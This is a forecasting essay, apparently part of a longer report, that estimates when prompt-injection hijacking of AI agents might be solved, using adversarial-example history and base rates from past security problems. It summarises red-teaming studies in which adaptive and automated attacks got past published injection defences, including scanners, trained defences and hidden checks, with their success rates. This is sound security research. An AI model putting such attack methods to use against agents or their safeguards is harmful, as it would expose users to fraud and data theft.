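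The attacker lowers every number with a positive weight and raises every number with a negative one, each by 8/255, or about 0.03. Each change lowers the total by only about 0.0003, but all 3,072 changes push the same way, so together they lower it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically shifts the total by about 0.02, so a classifier can cope well with noise and still fail under attack.

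Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker with a copy of the network can calculate which way to change each pixel, make a small change, and repeat.

### Training against the worst case

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it to classify the attacked images correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a minimisation over a worst case:

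> min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change to the image and θ is the set of numbers that training adjusts. The loss L is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. max_δ gives the highest loss that any permitted change to a particular image can cause. E averages this loss over all the images, and min_θ means choosing θ to make the average as small as possible. Ordinary training uses the same formula with δ fixed at zero.

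The usual limit for CIFAR-10 lets an attacker change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this is at most 8 steps.

Developers can't compute the inner maximum exactly, so they approximate it with a short attack on every training image. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that with the usual ten-step attack, each round of training takes nine times as much compute. If the short attack misses the worst change, the network learns to resist a weaker attacker than it will face.

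Mądry and colleagues' network classified 46% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack. This figure is its robust accuracy, the share of test images a model still classifies correctly after the attacker makes the most damaging change the limit allows. Testers can only try the attacks they know, so measured robust accuracy may be too high but never too low. The team still thought its findings suggested that "secure neural networks are within reach".

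### How published defences fared

Most rival defences did much worse. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference and left out two others that came with mathematical proofs. Seven of the nine interfered with the gradient, the calculation an attacker uses to work out which way to change each pixel. Some, for example, processed the image first, which left no usable gradient. The damaging images still existed, but standard attacks could no longer find them. The researchers substituted an approximate gradient and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The remaining two were forms of adversarial training, and Mądry and colleagues' version kept a robust accuracy of 47%.

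Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet they got past all 13 of the recent defences they chose to attack. Many developers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

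Together, the two teams broke 20 of 22 defences at least partly. These weren't a random sample, since Tramèr and colleagues chose defences to illustrate different ideas, though before they knew the results. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) provided a broader check by introducing AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for 48 of 49 models, but by more than 10 percentage points for only 13. Because AutoAttack doesn't adapt to each defence, the true differences may be larger. A forecaster should expect the published robust accuracy of a new defence to be too high, with roughly a one-in-four chance or more that it is over 10 points too high.

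AI agents have begun to automate adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues believed nobody could do. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code of real published defences, and the best agent broke 21% of them unaided. The models in that test are now well over a year old, so current ones can probably break more. Cheap automated attacks would expose weak defences sooner, but would also help real attackers.

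### The record since 2018

The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defended models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The table shows the best results for CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, next to the accuracy of the best ordinary model on unaltered images.

| Date | Best robust accuracy | Best ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | 93.6% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 99.4% |
| June 2022 | 66.6% | 99.5% |
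| 2023 | 71.1% | 99.5% |
| 2024 | 75.3% | 99.5% |

Robust accuracy rose by about 15 points in one year and then took five years to rise by another 16. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard et al., 2024) set the latest record by suppressing small variations inside a network that others had already trained. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found no leaderboard entry newer than 2024. Many researchers have moved on to attacks on language models, so the lack of newer entries doesn't necessarily mean that progress is impossible.

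The record model also gets 6.4% of unaltered images wrong, about 13 times the 0.5% error rate of the best ordinary model. Attacks cause it to misclassify about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right. On ImageNet, a harder set of larger photographs, the best robust accuracy is 62.1%, even though the attacker may change each value by only half as much.

These scores apply only to one type of change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) describes an attack that alters just a few pixels. Across several CIFAR-10 models, it succeeded on 455 images where an established set of few-pixel attacks had failed, while the older set succeeded on 263 where the new attack failed. Measured robustness can therefore fall when someone designs a new attack, even after years of testing.

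More computing power seems unlikely to solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes and fitted curves to the results. The curves levelled off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. Reaching human performance with the methods of the time would take about 10^30 calculations, roughly a billion times as many as their best model needed. This estimate is a very long extrapolation, and a better method could make it irrelevant.

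They also found that people scored only about 90% on the attacked images. In roughly a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. A realistic target is therefore about 90% rather than 100%, which puts the 2024 record 15 points short instead of 25.

By the standard used for the other problems, adversarial examples have not reached level 1 after 13 years, and therefore have not reached levels 2 or 3. Whether they have reached level 4 is a matter of judgement. Most people who use image recognition take no precautions against altered images, but this may be only because few criminals have a reason to alter them.

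### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, launched a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best results that AI systems would achieve on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Three of the benchmarks measured capabilities: competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice exams (MMLU) and video recognition. The fourth was robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. These are the results for the first year:

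| Benchmark | Predicted for June 2022 | Actual | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Forecasters underestimated progress on all three capability benchmarks and overestimated it on robustness. The robustness forecast was about a year too early, since robust accuracy did not pass the predicted 70.4% until 2023. Forecasters were further off on MATH, where they expected a score of 52% in 2025 and AI systems nearly reached it three years earlier.

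One contest can't show that robustness generally falls short of forecasts, though the contrast is suggestive. Only the MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, so the error on robustness was within the range they had allowed for. If exactly one of the four benchmarks was going to fall short of its forecast, there was a one in four chance that it would be robustness by luck alone. The prizes were small, averaging about $20 per participant for each question, and the website sometimes prevented forecasters from entering a wide enough range.

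Later forecasts of capabilities have been more accurate, though most of their errors have still been underestimates. Steinhardt's second review, *AI forecasting two years in*, covers only MATH and MMLU. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH in 2023 but again set their range for MMLU too low, while forecasters on Metaculus did better overall. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts were close on most benchmarks but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster writes that one of her January predictions about software tasks looked too conservative by early March.

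None of these later reviews scored a forecast of robustness. The contest is therefore a reason not to assume that resistance to attack will improve as fast as general ability, but it is too little evidence to estimate how much slower that improvement will be.

### How far the comparison with hijacking holds

The 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues showed that the cycle of published and broken defences has carried over to language models. In both fields, defences keep getting broken because an attacker needs only one method that works, so good average results can hide a serious weakness. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that newer language models have become harder to attack on average but have barely improved in the worst case.

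They also explain why language models are harder to defend than image classifiers. An image attacker has to keep the change to each pixel within 8/255 of its full range, but someone planting text in a web page can write almost anything, over as many pages as the agent will read. Developers therefore have no simple worst case to train against. Automated searches for attacks also work less well on text, where words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, and people write many of the best attacks.

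However, some features of hijacking favour the defender. A classifier receives a single grid of pixels, with nothing to indicate which values an attacker has changed. An agent's software can track which text came from the user and which from a stranger's email, because it fetched the email itself. A language model can also assess whether a request in that email makes sense given what the user asked for. Both could help, but the experiments by Ye and colleagues showed that text written in the right style can make a model misidentify its source, so this assessment is also open to attack.

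Rando and colleagues discuss a more hopeful view of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce forbidden content. A classifier has to output "cat" for some images and not others, whereas a model should never explain how to build a bomb, so developers might only need to suppress certain outputs. This doesn't help much with hijacking, because actions such as sending an email or paying a bill are harmful when an attacker asks for them but useful when the user does.

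The biggest difference is that a hijacked agent still has to act through other software, which can block the action. In the image tests, a wrong label is itself the failure, and nothing outside the classifier can correct it. Rando and colleagues accept that such safeguards around a model have protected users, but warn that complicated, secretive systems are hard for outsiders to test. The history of adversarial examples is therefore a good reason to be pessimistic about training a model to resist every attack, but a much weaker reason to be pessimistic about limiting what a hijacked agent can do.

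## Calculate base rates from the histories

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes a team, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members' estimates of when they would finish ranged from 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. About 40% had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert thought the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

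Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the first kind of estimate the inside view, because it starts from the details of the project. The expert's second answer was an outside view, which starts from what happened to similar projects. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of similar past cases, works out how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new case in that distribution. For British roads, Flyvbjerg used 172 completed projects, 80% of which cost at most 32% more than budgeted. A planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget on a road estimated at £100 million should therefore ask for £132 million.

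In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 61 articles and found generally positive results for the method, though one of the studies found an advantage only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. They also describe a trade-off between broad classes, whose many cases differ a lot from each other, and narrow classes, which have too few cases to be reliable. Security forecasters face both problems, since they have perhaps a dozen well-documented cases, which have much less in common than 172 roads do.

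### Choosing the cases

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls the choice of a reference class a matter of "both art and science". It is also where a forecaster can most easily cheat, perhaps without noticing, by remembering the cases whose endings fit the argument. The best protection is to write down the rules before looking up any outcomes. These are the rules for the table below:

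- The problem gives attackers a repeatable way to misuse a widely used technology.
- Somebody had described it publicly by 2016, so that every case has had at least ten years to be solved.
- The clock starts when people recognised the problem and stops at level 1 (a workable defence) or level 2 (the default in new products).
- If a problem has split into an easier and a harder part, as phishing and side channels have, both parts count.

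These rules help less than they should, because anyone who knows enough to list the cases already knows roughly how they ended.

| Problem | Recognised | First workable defence | Default in new products | Present state | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors in systems software | 1972 | 2015 | Open | Much old C and C++ code remains | Architectural |
| Bulk spam | 1994 | 2008 | 2008 | Contained | Incremental |
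| Fake login pages | 1995 | 2017 | Open | Most logins still exposed | Architectural |
| Fraudulent payment requests | 2013 | Open | Open | Large losses continue | None yet |
| Side channels: one key | 1996 | 2010 | 2015 | Mostly solved | Architectural |
| Side channels: shared hardware | 1973 | Open | Open | New leaks every year | None complete |
| Adversarial examples | 2013 | Open | Open | Best models still fail often | None complete |
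| SQL injection | 1998 | 1998 | 2015 | Rarer, but still widely reported | Architectural |
| In-band telephone signalling | 1961 | 1976 | 1985 | Obsolete | Architectural |
| Cross-site request forgery | 2001 | 2004 | 2020 | Many reported flaws, few known attacks | Architectural |
| Office macro malware | 1995 | 2016 | 2022 | Attackers use other file types | Architectural |
| Autorun worms | 2007 | 2009 | 2009 | Rare | Architectural |
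| Rowhammer | 2014 | Open | Open | Attacks still beat built-in protections | None complete |

Several dates are judgements, especially those for defaults. The FBI's figures for business email compromise begin in 2013, which supplies the start date for fraudulent payment requests, although the basic trick is much older. The cases without a history of their own are these:

- **SQL injection.** The hacker magazine *Phrack* published a description in December 1998, when parameterised queries already existed.
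- **In-band telephone signalling.** Telephone networks sent their control tones over the same line as the caller's voice. By 1961 callers were imitating the tones to make free calls, and in 1976 AT&T began moving the signals to a separate channel.
- **Office macro malware.** The Concept virus spread through Word documents in 1995. Later versions of Office asked before running a document's code, but attackers talked users into agreeing. Microsoft let administrators block code in files from the internet in 2016 and made that the default in 2022.
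- **Autorun worms.** Windows used to run programs automatically from USB drives, which helped the Conficker worm to infect millions of computers from late 2008. Windows 7 ended this in 2009.
- **Rowhammer.** Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed in 2014 that reading one row of a memory chip over and over can change data in neighbouring rows. Manufacturers have since built in protections, and researchers have broken them, most recently on DDR5 memory in 2025.

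Cross-site request forgery resembles hijacking, and its dates are easy to dispute. A malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in, such as a bank. The browser attaches the visitor's cookie, so the bank carries out the request. Peter W named the attack in *Cross-Site Request Forgeries* (2001) and complained that many web applications were good at identifying users but "terrible at verifying origins and intent". Shiflett gave developers some simple defences in *Cross-Site Request Forgeries* (2004). In *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery*, Barth, Jackson and Mitchell later found shortcomings in three major techniques. A site was safe only if its developers had added a defence correctly.

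Browser makers then changed the default. Chrome began to withhold cookies from most requests from other sites, and according to Chromium's *SameSite Updates*, the rollout target reached all users of recent versions in August 2020. The security researcher Scott Helme declared the attack dead. Yet MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks cross-site request forgery third, behind SQL injection. The ranking depends heavily on how many flaws people report, whether or not anyone exploits them. MITRE links no request-forgery flaws and only four SQL injection flaws to the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The table therefore counts both problems as having reached level 2, though a strict forecaster could reasonably disagree.

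The last column of the table shows that eight of the nine problems with a workable defence needed an architectural change, and incremental work was enough only for spam. This follows partly from the definition of level 1, since an adaptive attacker usually gets past anything less than an architectural change. But it still suggests that a forecaster who expects better training and filters to be enough against hijacking is predicting the rarer outcome.

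### From dates to a yearly chance

The hazard rate is the chance per year that a problem still unsolved is solved in that year. If the chance is the same every year, the estimate is a simple division:

> hazard rate = number of problems solved ÷ total years that all the problems spent unsolved

A solved problem contributes the years from recognition to solution. Memory errors, for example, contribute 43 years at level 1. An unsolved problem is a censored case. It contributes the years from recognition to 2026 but no solution, so adversarial examples contribute 13 years.

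For "defence exists", the nine solved problems contribute 134 years and the four open ones 91, for a total of 225. Nine solutions in 225 years is a rate of 4.0% a year. For "default in new products", seven problems were solved in 298 years, or 2.3% a year. At a yearly rate of h, the chance of a solution within t years is 1 − (1 − h)^t.

| | Solved | Years unsolved | Rate per year | Chance within five years | Same chance if open cases are dropped |
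|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence exists | 9 | 225 | 4.0% | 18% | 29% |
| Default in new products | 7 | 298 | 2.3% | 11% | 26% |

The last column shows the common mistake of averaging only how long the solved problems took. This leaves out the 91 years in which people worked on the other four and failed. For defaults, it more than doubles the estimate. Kahneman's curriculum expert would have made the same mistake by mentioning only the teams that took seven to ten years and leaving out the 40% that gave up.

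Nine solutions are too few to give a precise rate. If the true rate were 2.1% a year, 225 years would produce nine or more solutions about one time in 20. If it were 7.0%, they would produce nine or fewer about one time in 20. A rough 90% range for the rate is therefore 2.1% to 7.0% a year, or a 10% to 30% chance of a solution within five years. The corresponding range for defaults is 1.1% to 4.4% a year, or 5% to 20% within five years. These ranges account only for chance variation and assume that the cases are independent and the dates are correct.

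Changing a single date can affect the rates almost as much. Dating the problem of leaks on shared hardware from Spectre in 2018, instead of from Lampson's paper in 1973, removes 45 unsolved years and raises the level 1 rate from 4.0% to 5.0%. Treating SQL injection and request forgery as still open at level 2 lowers that level's rate from 2.3% to 1.6%.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. SQL injection, request forgery and autorun worms all had a workable defence within three years of being recognised. Hijacking is already 4.25 years old, so it can no longer be solved that quickly. Leaving out those three problems, and the first 4.25 years of the other ten, gives six solutions in 177.5 years. The rate falls to 3.4% a year, and the chance of a solution within five years falls to 16%.

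None of those ten problems got its defence between the ages of 4.25 and 9.25 years, the range hijacking is now entering. The earliest solutions after that came at 14 years. The lack of solutions in those five years could easily be chance, because if each problem had a 4% chance of being solved each year, all ten would go five years without a solution about 13% of the time.

### Two rules that need only the problem's age

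Other rules don't use the history of security. The best known is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has happened in S of n trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next trial at (S + 1)/(n + 2). It assumes that, before any trials, every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely.

Hijacking has gone four full years without a solution, so S is 0 and n is 4. The chance of a solution in the next year is 1/6, or 17%. If that year also passes without one, the chance for the following year drops to 1/7, and so on. The chance of no solution in the next five years is 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 × 8/9 × 9/10, or one half.

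*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) points out that the rule's estimate depends on what counts as a trial. Suppose a region has had no earthquake for ten years. If a trial is a decade, there has been one failure, and the chance of an earthquake in the next decade is 1/3. If a trial is a year, there have been ten failures, and the chance over the same decade is 10/21, or 48%, which contradicts the first estimate even though the region's history is the same.

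Their solution is to make the trials shorter and shorter until the length no longer matters. For an event that has not happened in T years, the chance that it still will not have happened after t more years then becomes

> T / (T + t)

The same formula follows from assuming that today is a random moment in the problem's life. The problem will last at least t more years if its present age is at most T/(T + t) of its full lifespan, and the chance that a random moment falls that early is T/(T + t).

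For a problem 4.25 years old:

- The chance of lasting another year is 4.25/5.25, or 81%, which leaves 19% for a solution.
- The chance of lasting another five years is 4.25/9.25, or 46%, which leaves 54%.

These chances are far above the 4% and 18% from the table of cases. A problem would have to be open for 24 years before the rule gave it a chance as low as 4% a year. The rule is based only on how long hijacking has been an open problem, and it gives young problems a high chance of being solved soon. Sevilla and Erdil warn that it gives poor guidance when the observation period has been short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. Most of the thirteen security problems took over a decade, which is such a reason, so the 54% deserves little weight.

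### Allowing for "never"

Both rules also assume that every problem is eventually solved, because T/(T + t) shrinks to zero as t grows. In 1932, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a rule that reserves some probability for a problem that nobody can solve. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, 2023) describes that rule and its variants as closer to common sense than Laplace's original.

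The simplest adjustment is to estimate the current probability that hijacking will never be solved, and apply the rule only to the rest.

| Chance today of "never" | Solved within one year | Solved within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 54% |
| 20% | 15% | 43% |
| 40% | 11% | 32% |
| 60% | 8% | 22% |

The first column has to be today's probability, not the one a forecaster would have given in 2022, because four years without a solution are some evidence for "never". The strength of that evidence depends on how quickly solvable problems are usually solved. If 20 of 100 problems like hijacking can never be solved, then under Laplace's rule with yearly trials, a fifth of the 80 solvable ones, or 16, would still be open after four years. The chance that an open problem is unsolvable would then have risen from 20% to 20/36, or 56%.

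At the historical rate of 4% a year, by contrast, about 68 of the 80 solvable problems would still be open after four years. The chance that hijacking is never solved would have risen only to 20/88, or 23%. The historical rate is better supported, so four years of failure is weak evidence that hijacking is unsolvable.

A forecaster who starts from the table of cases should not lower the estimate further to allow for the chance that a problem is never solved. The open cases in the table may include some that nobody will ever solve, and the years they have stayed open already lower the rate.

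### What distorts the count

People remember spectacular failures, so a list of security problems written from memory will contain too many like Spectre, which is the subject of hundreds of papers. Few people still talk about the "ping of death", a malformed network message that could crash many computers in 1996 and that software makers patched within months. Leaving out such problems makes the calculated rate too low. This matters less for hijacking, because problems solved within months are weak evidence about one that has already lasted four years. Forgotten problems that took six or eight years to solve would matter more, and some may be missing, because the table has a gap between three years and 14.

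Definitions change too. In 2009 a group of security experts listed the 25 most dangerous programming errors. Dark Reading's *The List Developers Need To Know* reprinted them as mistakes that the industry should try to eradicate. Joe Jarzombek (2025) found five of them still on the 2025 list and asked at what point releasing software with such errors becomes negligence. He left out code injection, which is also on both lists and brings the count to six.

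The lists don't show that the industry dealt with the other 19 in 16 years. The 2009 list had one broad entry for errors at the boundaries of a memory buffer, while the 2025 list has five narrower ones. MITRE (2025) explains that a change in the underlying data let more specific entries in. Use-after-free bugs rose from just outside the top 25 in MITRE's 2010 edition to seventh in 2025.

Start dates can be just as uncertain. A reader of *Announcement* (Robert, 2007), a mailing-list post about request forgery, pointed out that an internet standard from February 1997 already mentions the attack. Counting from then, safe defaults took 23 years to arrive instead of 19.

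### Trying other reference classes

A list that experts wrote before anyone knew the outcomes avoids much of this. In 1995 the InfoSec Research Council, a group of US agencies that funded security research, named nine hard problems, and in 2005 it named eight more. The National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025) reviews progress on these problems. It describes secure communication as largely solved as a research problem, and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic, as no longer a significant threat to large providers. It describes many of the others as still unsolved, in theory or in practice.

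On a strict reading of the 1995 list, only secure communication was solved. It was open for ten years, until practical solutions were in general use by 2005, and the other eight problems were open for 30 years each. That is one solution in 250 problem-years, or 0.4% a year. A more generous reading also counts denial of service as solved in 2005, when large companies could already defend themselves. That gives two solutions in 230 problem-years, or 0.9% a year.

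These rates are probably too low for a specific attack like hijacking. One of the nine problems was "application security", which includes SQL injection, request forgery and many other attacks. Engineers could solve half a dozen of them and the problem would still count as unsolved. The council also chose problems because they were hard, and the count starts when they were listed, not when they were discovered, so it omits any that were solved early. But a forecaster who thinks of hijacking as "making agents secure" is asking about a problem nearly as broad as application security.

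Narrowing the class of cases can change the base rate considerably, as splitting the original 13 shows. Hijacking resembles problems in which a system treats outside data as commands. The telephone tones, SQL injection, macros and autorun worms are of this kind, and all four were solved, in a total of 38 years. Hijacking also resembles problems in which a person or system has to judge whether a message or image is what it seems. Spam, fraudulent payment requests and adversarial examples are of this kind, with one solution in 40 years.

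Mathematics is a more distant comparison, but it has better records. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a study for the research group AI Impacts, Bergal collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and the dates they were proposed and settled. She used the Kaplan–Meier method, which handles censored cases without assuming a constant rate. The share of conjectures still open starts at 100%. At each age when a conjecture was settled, the method reduces that share by the fraction settled among those still under observation. A conjecture that is still open counts as under observation up to its present age, then drops out without counting as solved.

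The result closely fits a constant rate of about 0.6% a year, or a half-life of 117 years. The same method gives a median of 15 years to a workable defence for the 13 security problems. Engineers may solve security problems sooner because they can change the system they are defending, while a mathematician can't change a conjecture to make it easier to prove.

Bergal lists biases that could make the base rate too high or too low. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody has proved it, but very hard conjectures also tend to be more famous. Her data were last updated in 2020, before AI changed the pace of mathematics and, as Quanta Magazine (2026) reports, brought new people to work on open problems.

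| Reference class | Solved | Years unsolved | Rate per year | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 security problems | 9 | 225 | 4.0% | 18% |
| The ten still open at 4.25 years, from that age | 6 | 177.5 | 3.4% | 16% |
| Outside data treated as commands | 4 | 38 | 10.5% | 43% |
| Messages or images that must be judged | 1 | 40 | 2.5% | 12% |
| 1995 hard problems, generous reading | 2 | 230 | 0.9% | 4% |
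| 1995 hard problems, strict reading | 1 | 250 | 0.4% | 2% |
| Mathematical conjectures | – | – | 0.6% | 3% |

The five-year chance ranges from 2% to 43% depending on the choice of class, a much wider range than the 10% to 30% that luck would explain. The classes don't deserve equal weight, because the 43% depends on only four cases, two of them solved by switching off a feature that most people could do without. The lowest figures come from problems much broader than hijacking, or from a different field.

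The fairest comparison is with the ten problems that were still unsolved when they were as old as hijacking is now. Their record suggests a starting estimate of about a 16% chance of a workable defence within five years, though anything from 5% to 30% would be defensible. Adjusting for age in the same way gives a 2.4% chance per year of safe defaults in new products, or about 12% within five years.

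## Check how an agent-hijacking test was run

The base rate doesn't include what researchers have measured about hijacking itself. Their results could justify an estimate above or below 16%, but published attack success rates range from 0% to 100%, sometimes for the same model. When Nasr and colleagues tested an agent running on GPT-5 Mini, a standard attack never hijacked it, but an automated search that could try up to 800 versions of an attack hijacked it in 75% of scenarios.

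Six questions about a test explain most gaps of this kind:

- Did the attackers replay known attacks, or adapt them to the model and its defences?
- How many attempts did they have, and does the rate count attempts or scenarios?
- What could they see of the agent's work?
- Did the model face the attack alone, or with safeguards such as input scanners?
- Was the agent calling tools, writing code, browsing the web or operating a desktop?
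- Did the testers also measure how much useful work the agent completed?

### Scoring security and usefulness together

Nobody can hijack an agent that refuses every task, so a low attack success rate means little by itself. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that scores both security and usefulness. The test simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 injection tasks, such as sending money to the attacker. Pairing each user task with every injection task in the same setting gives 629 cases.

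Each task comes with a short program that checks the outcome, for example by looking for a transfer in the simulated bank account. The researchers didn't use a language model as the judge, because an attack might hijack the judge too. They report three scores:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of cases in which it completes the user task without harmful side effects.
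- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of cases in which it completes the injection task.

An input scanner cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o to about 8%, but it raised so many false alarms that benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, fell sharply.

An agent can also score well on security because it isn't capable enough to complete the attacker's task. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to hijack, and suggest that weaker ones often tried the attacker's task and failed. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo checks for this by also giving the agent the injection task as an ordinary request.

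The average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, where attackers control much of what the agent reads. No attack completed one travel task, which required two unrelated harmful actions.

The researchers also varied what the attacker knew. Addressing the user and the model by their correct names raised the attack's success rate only from 45.8% to 47.7%, while getting the model's name wrong cut it to 23.7%. An attacker who doesn't know the names can leave them out, so keeping them secret offers little protection.

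### Known attacks and tailored attacks

AgentDojo came with a few general-purpose attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is very easy to build a weak defence that stops one particular attack, and they expected other researchers to add adaptive attacks.

In January 2025 CAISI published the results of doing so. It tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models at resisting hijacking, and the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for this model, using some of the office tasks and keeping the rest for the test. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on those remaining tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so they didn't depend on quirks of one simulated office.

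Anthropic's work had helped, since the upgraded model resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor did. But the 11% figure was a poor guide to what a few skilled people could do once they targeted the new version.

Nasr and colleagues did the same for 12 published defences in October 2025. In their automated search, one language model generated versions of an attack, another scored how close each came to succeeding, and the search built on the best. They also trained attacking models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and ran a contest for human attackers.

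| Approach | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on example attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate model that detects attacks | Protect AI | 90% or more |
| | PromptGuard | Over 90% |
| | Model Armor | 90% or more |
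| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker shouldn't know about | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Most of the original rates were near zero. MetaSecAlign's developers, for example, reported 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks. The rates in the table are not strictly comparable between defences, because each comes from roughly the same test that the defence's developers had used. RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the tests of StruQ and Data Sentinel involved no tools.

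PIGuard seems to be the best of the 12, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Some of its apparent security may therefore come from blocking harmless text.

The number of attempts also mattered. The median successful search needed 13 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence and 110 against GPT-5 Mini with MELON. Thirteen was the lowest median for any combination of model and defence, so a test that stopped after ten attempts would have missed more than half of the successes.

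Surviving an automated search is not enough either. In 29 scenarios that both the search and the human contestants attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in each. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people took part and the search ran only once per scenario. But the best single contestant among those who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

All 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested are incremental. They left out systems in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, because the attacks were bound to fail against such systems in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that these systems suit only some tasks. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on the incremental defences of 2025, but they provide almost no evidence about architectural change.

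### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

A success rate can measure the share of attempts that worked or the share of targets that failed at least once. In *Current State of AI Agent Security* (2025), Andy Zou of Gray Swan said an earlier competition had a 100% success rate and also produced one violation in every 25 chats. Both figures are correct, because every agent eventually failed but most attempts did not work.

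The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026, shows the same contrast. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these scenarios, 18 involved tools, 15 involved coding and 8 involved operating a computer through its screen. The organisers hid the models' names so that contestants couldn't pick the one with the weakest reputation.

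Contestants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. They could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging. They submitted 67,634, and 12.8% of those succeeded, so a reader who overlooks this selection could quote a rate four times as high.

The rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also varied by surface:

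| Surface | All models | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 4.8% | 0.6% | 8.9% |
| Computer screen | 3.1% | 1.1% | 16.2% |
| Coding | 2.5% | – | – |

Every model except these two was weakest on tools, so a customer can't infer a model's safety on a desktop from the average for tools. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that coding looked safer partly because they built the coding scenarios from real transcripts, which may resemble the models' safety training.

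Even the best model looks much weaker when successes are counted by scenario instead of by attempt. Contestants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, or 35%. They made about 12,000 attempts against it, or roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken it in about 80% of the scenarios, so the successes were concentrated in the easier ones. Still, 35% is far above the limit of one in 40 set in the laboratory question.

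### Did the attackers run out of ideas?

For every model, total successes rose almost linearly with the number of attempts, so a thousand attempts late in the competition produced roughly as many successes as a thousand early on. If contestants had been using up a small stock of weaknesses, later attempts should have succeeded less often.

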